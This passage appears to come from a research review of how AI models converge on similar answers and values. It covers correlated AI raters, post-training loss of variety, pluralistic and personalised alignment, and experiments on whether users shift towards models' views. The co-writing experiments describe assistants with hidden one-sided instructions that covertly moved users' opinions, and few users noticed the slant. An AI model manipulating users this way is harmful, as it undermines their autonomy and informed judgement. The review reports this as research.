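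In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each picked 14 sentences had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had almost 9. Part of this overlap arises because readers and models tend to pick sentences in similar places, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that position and length alone would produce. The table shows the remaining overlap as a percentage of the sentences each reader or model picked.

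| Pair | Overlap beyond position and length |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 20% |
| Median of all 153 pairs of models | 9% |
| Median pair of small models | 4% |
| Two readers | 4% |

Switching from GPT-5.4 to its rival changes the selection only a little more than running GPT-5.4 again. The similarity has also grown over time, from a median overlap of about 6% between two models from 2024 to 18% between two from 2026. Newer models also agreed more with readers, but no model agreed with them detectably more than readers agreed with each other.

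Some of the gap may exist because the models all received the same instruction, while readers highlighted whatever they wanted to remember or quote. Nakayashiki and Watanabe see the readers' lack of instructions as an advantage, since instructions would make people more alike. But a student and a journalist who highlight the same article for different reasons might have agreed much more if someone had asked them both for the most important sentences. The team also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they selected from the models' choices in the same random way, the gap between the two leading models and two readers halved.

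### Facts, decisions and shared mistakes

Models may also differ in how many facts they mention. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Their diversity score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied:

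diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each claim's share of the total. Two equally common claims score 2, but if one of them makes up 90% of the mentions, the score falls to about 1.4.

The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher, so GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The method probably understates search's lead. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), mistakenly gives the gap as "18.7 per cent less".

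Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains. Letting a model consult web pages raised its score considerably, while larger models scored lower than smaller ones. A higher score isn't always better, because some of the extra claims may be false or irrelevant. For five of the eight countries the team checked, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language.

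Wright and colleagues' results are compatible with the growing agreement that Nakayashiki and Watanabe found, because each company's model can mention more facts than its predecessor while all the models increasingly mention the same ones. Wright and colleagues measured the range of facts each model mentions, but a user who consults two chatbots also needs to know how much those ranges overlap.

Models' decisions about people are less alike than their metaphors about time. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks of the kind that might inform decisions about individuals. They found similarity between models, but few people were excluded by all of them. Rewording the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions. An applicant rejected by one model would therefore usually have a chance elsewhere, if employers or lenders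 used different models.

Models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all of them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) revisited two earlier studies of shared errors and accounted for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That doesn't settle the matter, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same weakness, the questions it affects just look hard. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models, those models' errors seemed almost unrelated, but the correlation between them reappeared as the team added other companies' models to the analysis. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure where it is strongest. The team also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty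 can explain away any pattern of agreement, so whether models agree "too much" always depends on the choice of baseline.

### AI raters from different companies

A company might hope to cancel out one AI rater's biases by adding raters from other companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

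The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Under the formula for correlated ratings, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human raters was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

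Kohli also allowed for difficulty, but measured it by how much the human raters disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voters. The measure doesn't count a blind spot that only the models share as difficulty, but it may also miss items that are hard for any model and easy for people. An answer was counted as wrong if most people didn't give it, so where people were narrowly split, nine models that sided with the minority may have shared an interpretation rather than made a mistake.

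When raters choose between condolence messages, shared tastes matter more than shared errors. On a task of choosing the better of two answers, Kohli's panel was also equivalent to about two independent votes. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which AI judges preferred text that resembled their own output. Suppose people choose the secular reply 60% of the time and AI raters choose it 90% of the time. The gap between the two replies' scores is then 0.41 with people's ratings and ln 9, or about 2.2, with the AI ratings. Adding AI raters from other companies doesn't reduce this gap if they have the same preference.

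Jiang and colleagues found that AI raters are worse at matching people's average ratings when people disagree, but people match each other less well on those answers too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of software documentation, such as the short messages in which programmers explain a change to their code. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the messages, at least two people differed by two points or more, and agreement among the six was weak.

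Earlier comparisons had made AI judges look better than people on such items. He and colleagues traced much of this to researchers comparing the AI with the panel's median, which smooths out individual quirks, but comparing people with one another. When the team compared each person with the median of the others, GPT-4's apparent advantage shrank. On disputed summaries of code, a human put in the AI judge's place showed the same apparent advantage. Across all items, the AI judges did worse than people, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

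AI raters' labels reflect some of the disagreement among people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers studies in which three people labelled each text. In the more reliable studies, 13 models matched the third person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when they disagreed. Only a fourth person's labels could show whether that is worse than human performance. The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided people. The drop was smaller in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where an AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.80 against the most common human label when three or four of five people had chosen it, and about 0.76 when only two had.

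A company could therefore use disagreement among AI raters as a rough sign that people might disagree too. But agreement among the raters doesn't guarantee that most people share their view. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they still contradicted the human majority 9% of the time. And even when the raters' disagreement correctly predicts that people will disagree about an answer, the company can't learn from it what each side would have preferred.

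### From similar answers to similar values

The models' river metaphors reveal little about their values. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested values more directly by making models choose between them. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability, and the team grouped these values into four broader ones. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then each picked an option without explaining why.

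All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, which had the lowest success rate of the four values. They adapted to the subject, giving more weight to security on a women's advice forum than on a career forum. But models from three companies in two countries had the same broad preference, which is better evidence of shared values than a shared metaphor would be.

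The lack of a human comparison matters more here than it did for metaphors. People seldom ask strangers whether to keep a happy friendship, so the option labelled "connection" may often have meant staying with someone who had behaved badly, and most people might have advised against it too. Each label also assigns an option only one value, although an option such as moving to a city can serve several. Outside the test, a chatbot can ask questions or set out both sides without choosing, so these forced choices may overstate how strongly it would push anyone.

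Answers can express the same values in very different styles, and answers with high similarity scores can express different values. A religious and a secular condolence message may be equally gentle, equally long and use many of the same words, and score above 0.8. Advice to leave a husband and advice to stay with him can differ by a single word. Similar answers from two companies' models therefore don't show that the models share values.

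Repeated ideas still matter for training, because adding a rival's answers gives raters little more choice if they contain the same idea. Researchers could compare values more directly by giving dilemmas like those of Chen and colleagues to a large sample of people and to many companies' models.

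## Training experiments that vary the answers offered, the raters and the aggregation rule

To learn whether a narrow choice of answers affects the trained model, a researcher has to change the candidate answers, keep everything else the same and train again. Zhang and colleagues did this before they collected their Community Alignment dataset. Other teams have changed the raters, the way of handling disagreement, or the kind of data a model learns from.

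### One set of prompts, three sets of answers

The team took the opening prompts from PRISM and gave each one three sets of candidate answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the first set, sampling each answer independently. The second set came from PRISM itself and was written by 21 models. Llama also wrote the third set, but was instructed to produce four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

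That instruction is a simple form of negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. When Llama writes four replies to the bereaved user in a single output, each reply is conditioned on the earlier ones, so a secular reply makes a religious one more likely to follow, even though the instruction doesn't mention religion or any other particular value.

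On the prompts from the five-country survey, the instruction raised the share of four-answer sets that contained a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, averaged over the models. The share containing an answer that expressed survival values rose from 30% to 53%. If each independent draw had the same chance of being traditional, the 15% figure would imply a chance of about 4%, and a company would need about 23 draws per prompt to reach 60%.

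The team then tested whether models could learn a preference from each set. A judge built on GPT-4o picked the more traditional answer to each PRISM prompt, as if every rater wanted traditional answers. It did the same for secular-rational, survival and self-expression values. Two Llama models, a small one and a large one, learned from the judge's choices in four ways:

- In prompt steering, the model reads ten prompts with their preferred answers before it responds, and its internal numbers stay the same.
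- Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the preferred answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how their scores compare.

Finally, the judge compared the adapted models' answers with the original models'. When trained on independently drawn answers, the three methods that change the model itself produced win rates close to 50%, so the models had learned very little about the value. Using 21 models rather than one to supply the training answers made little difference. With negatively correlated answers, win rates rose to around 70–90%. Even secular-rational preferences became easier to learn, presumably because two similar secular answers contain little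 information about why someone would prefer one.

No people took part in these runs. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, and it agreed with the team's hand labels on 86% of comparisons for the traditional–secular dimension and 78% for the other. Because one judge did both, the test can show whether a model can learn a consistent preference from the data, even if some of the judge's labels are wrong. For example, if the judge labelled formal language as traditional, a model that learned to write formally would still win. But the test can't show whether religious people would like the resulting replies.

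Each run also assumed a unanimous public, so the experiment tests a remedy for link 1 but does not address link 3. If every pair contained one religious and one secular reply, and 40% of raters were firm believers, the religious reply would be picked 40% of the time, however rarely the model wrote religious replies by default. A model that imitated those picks would give religious replies 40% of the time in every round, which removes one cause of narrowing in link 5. Training with an ordinary reward model would still turn the same votes into 98% secular and 2% religious replies if the penalty were weak enough.

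The method takes little extra work, since it needs only a different instruction. Its weakness is that it relies on Llama's portrayal of diverse values. If a believer rejected a clumsy religious reply, the data would wrongly imply that they had rejected religious replies in general. For the opening prompts in Community Alignment, the team therefore showed raters three negatively correlated answers alongside one ordinary answer. Companies can also protect rare answers after generating them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that selects training examples to keep answers that are both good and rare.

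### Raters who prefer familiar text

Offering varied answers may not be enough if raters tend to pick the most familiar-sounding one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological findings that people come to like what they have met before and tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

One test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The result held for two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

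In their mathematical version, the reward has two parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

Here α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the standard formula for the trained model gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

Suppose that α equals β, which makes the exponent 2, and that the religious and secular replies are equally useful. A model that starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the secular reply ends up at 361 to 1. The religious reply falls from 5 in 100 replies to about 3 in 1,000, although no rater disliked it.

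Suppose α again equals β, the replies start at 60/40, and training runs for three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. The final split is about 84/16 if ordinary human writing continues to determine what sounds familiar, but about 96/4 if raters get used to whatever the current model writes. Link 4 could therefore speed up narrowing even if nobody's beliefs changed.

The team estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, but those figures can't be used directly in the formula because they come from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The pairs were also matched only on correctness. Text with a high probability under a base model may be clearer too, and raters would have good reason to reward that. Such text also won't seem typical to everyone. A churchgoer may find a prayer more familiar than advice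 about healing, so changing the raters could change the direction of the bias.

As a remedy, the team asked models for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They argue that asking for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution tends to produce a spread like the one the base model learned. They tested this on 100 tasks each for poems, stories and jokes. In a smaller study, people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

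| | One answer per request | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic diversity score (0–100) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating (1–4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

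On the automatic scores, asking for several answers at once accounts for more than half of the improvement, and for nearly 90% of it on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports no benefit, or even a loss, from adding the probabilities. When GPT-4o gave up to 50 answers to simple questions, its answers covered 90% of the possibilities without probabilities and 84% with them. The benefit may therefore come from having the model write its answers together, which negatively correlated sampling also does.

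Asking for probabilities lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models, but having the model reason first improved quality in larger ones. The method gives a company more varied candidate answers, so it acts on link 1. It doesn't remove typicality bias, because raters who see five varied jokes may still choose the most familiar. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort without using the method will still get its usual reply.

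### When models lose their variety

If human ratings were the main cause of narrowing, most of the loss of variety should happen once a model starts learning from preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and compared the answers' meanings using embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

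| Training stage | Think (reasons before answering) | Instruct (answers directly) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The models lost the most variety before they had seen any preference data. Think had learned to imitate answers from just two other models, and its variety on PRISM prompts fell by 78% over all of training. Instruct started fine-tuning from the already narrow Think version but learned from a broader mix of examples. It recovered part of the lost variety, which suggests that broader examples help. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without the other two stages, preserved 93% of the variety.

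A company could therefore recruit excellent raters and still show them narrow answers, because the model learned its habits from other models' writing. To fix this, the company would have to change the fine-tuning examples, which come before link 1 and determine how varied the candidate answers can be.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing, because base models make more mistakes and wrong answers differ from one another. When Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone, only 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of simple programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following exact instructions. The loss is harder to dismiss in creative writing. An automated judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but a set of 16 stories contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct ones after training, down from 6.9.

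They conclude that changes made when a model is in use cannot restore variety on their own, because suppressing Think's written reasoning made its answers less accurate but no more varied. The *Verbalized Sampling* team instead asked for several answers together, and reported that this recovered about two-thirds of a base model's diversity. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had less success with simple changes to prompts and sampling. Their models kept writing positive reviews of books that had divided real readers.

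*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) looks for narrowing in how models represent concepts. In one task, people had twice chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", so disagreement between people can be separated from one person's inconsistency. In the other task, people had judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The team gave both tasks to ten open models, using different prompts and levels of randomness to simulate individuals.

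No model matched the human variety across the tests. Versions trained on human or AI preferences were mostly no more varied than their counterparts, although Gemma models were an exception when the team varied only the randomness. The released versions may differ in more than their preference training, so comparing them isolates the effect of that training less well than comparing the Olmo stages. The comparison still suggests that narrowing extends beyond style, since raters have no obvious reason to care which colour goes with "obligation".

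### Training on people's own answers

A company can also train a model on what people say in their own words rather than on their choices between the model's answers. Two studies of this approach reached nearly opposite results.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, using 20 respondents from each. The models then answered 31 questions as particular people, such as a Chinese woman who works as a teacher. Fine-tuning made their answers match those of real respondents more often, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But it also made the answers given for people from different countries more alike. The difference between countries was 17.5 to 31.2 points before fine-tuning and below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 among real people.

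Both changes can happen together because a model that always gives a group's most common answer matches more of its members than one that reproduces the group's split. Some models even gave an answer that most people hadn't chosen. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always said "not very much", a middle option close to most people's answers.

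Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that enough training on human answers can bring the variety of a model's answers close to that of people's. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers match. This chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for a public split 60/40, and 0.96 for a chatbot that gives the secular reply 98 times in 100. Dividing the chatbot's figure by the public's gives 1.85, and a ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow.

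Researchers fine-tuned four small models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The fourth model started close to the human level, but small amounts of training pushed its ratio as high as 2.2 before it fell back toward 1. On programming tasks, two models were initially more varied than human programmers and became less varied with training, so fine-tuning can either increase or reduce variety.

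They also proved that the gap between the two chances of a match is at most the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the public's answers to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.1. A model that closely reproduces the public's answers therefore can't be much narrower than the public. But a model can be as varied as the public without reproducing its answers. A chatbot that gave the religious reply 60% of the time would also score 0.52, but it would reverse the majority and minority.

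The two studies may conflict partly because they measured the models' answers differently. Skobelev and colleagues calculated the probability that a model assigned to each option, while *Aligned but Flattened* counts the answers that models gave. A model can assign 60% to one option and 40% to another, yet give the first every time if its settings always select the most likely option. The studies also compare different kinds of variation, one within a demographic group and the other between people from different countries.

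Distributional training teaches a model to match how a population's answers are spread across the options. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,050 US opinion-poll questions, along with the share of people who had chosen each answer. For example, when asked how high a priority the government should give to education spending, 54% of people said a top priority, 34% important but not top, 8% lower and 4% none. On questions held back from training, the average distance between the model's shares and the public's fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after.

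Making the original model's answers more random reduced the distance to 0.17, so over half of the improvement required no retraining. Open-ended questions were harder. On questions from the game show *Family Feud*, about 30% of the time the original model gave no answer that matched any from the people surveyed. Training cut this to 20% on new questions. Unexpectedly, the model trained on short game-show answers also lost some of its ability to write creatively. The model was very small, and larger ones might do better.

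Training on answers in the right proportions addresses links 1 and 3, because people supply the answers and a minority view keeps its share. It doesn't solve link 2, since the model can only match the people who took the survey. It is also hard to extend to chatbots. Pollsters can ask thousands of people about education spending, but few people have written a condolence message for a stranger. A bereaved person also needs a reply that suits them, not one drawn at random from public opinion.

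### Different groups of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, varied both the raters and the method for handling their disagreements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety training had given to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men's toxicity ratings were about 18% lower than women's for the same answers, and conservatives' ratings for emotional awareness were about 27% higher than liberals'.

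The team then trained seven models on balanced subsets of these ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and using White raters' instead of Black raters' raised them by 0.046. The choice of raters therefore affects the trained model, as link 2 requires. These scores don't show that one group's ratings are better, because GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard to every model, and that standard may be closer to one group's idea of emotional awareness.

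How the team handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Each answer had about three raters on average, and they disagreed about 85% of the time. The team handled these disagreements in five ways and trained models on the resulting toxicity ratings.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
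| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Averaging the ratings did almost as well with about a third as many training examples, so the extra examples may explain little of the advantage. An average preserves information that a majority vote discards, such as one person finding an answer very toxic when two others are unconcerned. Using only answers on which all raters agreed did poorly, but that result is less informative because only about 260 of the 1,761 answers would have qualified. In another comparison, a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no scale.

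These results concern only toxicity. Ali and colleagues did not measure whether minority views became more common in the model's answers, and averaging can help a model avoid offending a minority without helping it say what the minority wants to hear. On link 3, the experiment shows that a majority vote discards useful information, but it does not show whether the alternatives would preserve a religious reply. Keeping that information has a modest cost, since the company only has to pay several people to rate each answer and record their ratings separately.

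### Rules written by the public

Letting the public write a model's instructions also changes who influences it. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with an early version of Claude's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 proposals.

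The team grouped participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and scored each proposal by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported a proposal, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.723 cutoff for inclusion. The team chose that cutoff to keep the public constitution about as long as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, but the multiplication also lets a smaller group block a proposal that the larger one likes. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other favoured offering religious comfort to people who seem to want it, the proposal would score 0.45 and fail. The method is good at finding common ground, but a smaller group can't use it to add a rule that only its own members want.

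Anthropic trained two models that differed only in whether they used a constitution from the public or Anthropic's own. They performed about equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them similarly helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. However, its answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give opinions, following the public's wish for impartiality.

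The process therefore changed who wrote the rules, a version of link 2, but did not make the model's opinions more like the public's. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so the experiment left the ordinary raters' influence in place. The team also used a good deal of judgement in removing some proposals, merging others and rewording the rest as training instructions.

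### A different reward for each user

Personalised training gives the reward model information about who is asking. Suppose that 60 users in 100 are secular and 40 are religious, and that each picks the reply matching their own outlook nine times in ten. The model initially gives the religious reply 5% of the time, and the company trains it with β = 0.5. If the company pools everyone's choices, the secular reply gets 58% of the votes, and training cuts religious replies to 2.7%. With separate rewards for the two groups, religious users would get the religious reply 81% of the time, and secular users would hardly ever get it.

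Personalisation can be a strong remedy for link 3, but it still depends on link 1. Even if all 19 comparisons from a typical PRISM participant were about grief, fewer than two would contain both kinds of reply if the pairs were drawn at random from this model. If every pair included both, all 19 could help the reward model learn what the person wanted. A lack of informative pairs could help explain why PRISM's returning participants only slightly preferred the personalised model to the pooled one.

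Giving similar users a shared reward model would require less data from each of them, but the company would have to decide which users are alike. Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every group they examined, so training on a group's ratings would again leave some members with a model that doesn't suit them. Individual training avoids this but requires more information about each person, and it leaves link 4 in place. If a believer's clicks shift towards secular replies after a year of reading them, her personal reward model will shift too, and its training data will include no other believers' ratings to counteract the change.

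## Experiments on whether users move towards the model's views

A believer will choose secular replies more often only if using a chatbot changes what she thinks, or at least what she chooses. Researchers have tested parts of this by randomly assigning some people to work with an AI and others to work alone. They have measured the wording of what people write, the ideas in it, the opinions people state afterwards, and the choices they make between options. Only the choices go straight into preference data, and any one of these can change without the others. For example, someone can let autocomplete finish a sentence about prayer without changing her faith.

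### Opinions after writing with a one-sided assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) reported the first such result for opinions on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 US adults to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. The task took about six minutes on average.

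People writing with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Each group's writing differed from the control group's by about 0.5 standard deviations. Convenience explains some of this shift, which was nearly twice as large among the quickest writers as among those who took four to six minutes.

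Stated opinions moved less than half as far. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% called its suggestions unbalanced. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants what they had believed before the task. The assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A company that only asks users whether its chatbot has changed their minds will therefore probably underestimate the chatbot's influence.

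Several of the same researchers, including Mor Naaman of Cornell University, later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those given autocomplete slanted in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without autocomplete. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, even participants who hadn't accepted any suggestions shifted.

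Another group in that experiment read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete, and their opinions shifted less. A bereaved user reads a chatbot's reply rather than writing it jointly with the model, so the autocomplete results may overstate how much reading a reply would shift their opinions.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and tested whether warnings help. The team recorded people's views weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used the slanted assistant moved away from their earlier positions, while the control group did not. Telling people about the slant before or straight after they wrote made no difference. The team suspects that a warning might have to appear next to the suggestion.

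Whether the shift lasts is unknown. A Chinese newspaper article by 刘 (2026), *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同質化*, says the shift was still visible weeks later, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. Those weeks passed between the first survey and the writing session, and Dolan reports that the team measured only short-term effects.

All these assistants had instructions to take one side, so the experiments show the effect a slanted model can have. An ordinary chatbot may influence users much less. A shift in average opinion also doesn't necessarily make opinions less varied. If everyone moves half a point in the same direction, they disagree as much as before, unless some reach the end of the scale.

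The results show why the number of different models people use matters. The two assistants in the social media experiment pushed opinion in opposite directions by almost the same amount. Average opinion would move by about 0.2 standard deviations if everyone used the same assistant, but by less than 0.02 if half the public used each, with a slight rise in disagreement.

### The same autocomplete in India and the United States

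A model can also influence its users without instructions to take sides. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a public figure, a festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o provided autocomplete for 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans. It received the topic but no instructions about culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival.

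| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier identified the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the leave request only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |

The rise in similarity equals 0.44 standard deviations. AI made Indians' texts more like those of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, but made Americans' texts more like those of unaided Indians by only 0.12. When participants wrote the leave request with AI, the classifier did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time.

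This is good evidence about wording but much weaker evidence that people changed, because GPT-4o wrote about 53% of the text in the Indians' pieces and 42% in the Americans'. Two texts can become more alike simply because the same program wrote about half of each. The statistical tests also make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as separate observations although only 118 people wrote the texts.

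Participants' choices of subject, which are better evidence of what they actually like, hardly changed. The share of Indians naming an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44% with AI, but in such small groups that difference could easily be chance. Three Indians with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none without it did. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to have shown a change in preferences and call for more research on the question. Participants spent roughly three minutes on each piece with AI, and nobody tested how they wrote afterwards without it.

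One of the paper's examples resembles the case of the bereaved user. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps, sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations", but no worship. The second writer may be just as devout as the first, but a model trained on texts like the second would learn a more secular Diwali than the one people celebrate. Writing with AI could therefore narrow the training data even if it didn't change people's beliefs.

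### How alike people's ideas become

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories either alone or with story ideas from a language model. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative and enjoyable, but those stories were more like one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains from using AI while the range of stories shrinks.

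A Korean-language summary by Lee (2026), *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, reports that the experiment had 293 writers and 600 readers. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range found among unaided stories when writers had one AI idea, and by 8.9% when they could choose from up to five. Offering several ideas from one model therefore restored little of the lost variety. Similarly, drawing extra candidate answers from one chatbot often adds little choice.

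De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing the work of people who used AI with that of people who didn't. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that work made with AI was more similar by an average of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI is higher than about 63% of the scores without it, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that a preference for publishing striking results explained the difference.

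*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the uniformity was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker when they listed uses for a paperclip. Perhaps a defined problem has a few obvious solutions, which the AI gives everyone.

A few of the pooled studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas were still more alike than other people's. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this as preliminary. Lee describes a separate seven-day experiment in which participants' creativity scores fell sharply once they lost access to ChatGPT, but their work was still becoming more similar months later. If that result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that an effect can last after people stop using AI. But it concerns creative ideas, and someone can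 pick up common plots without changing their views on religion or politics.

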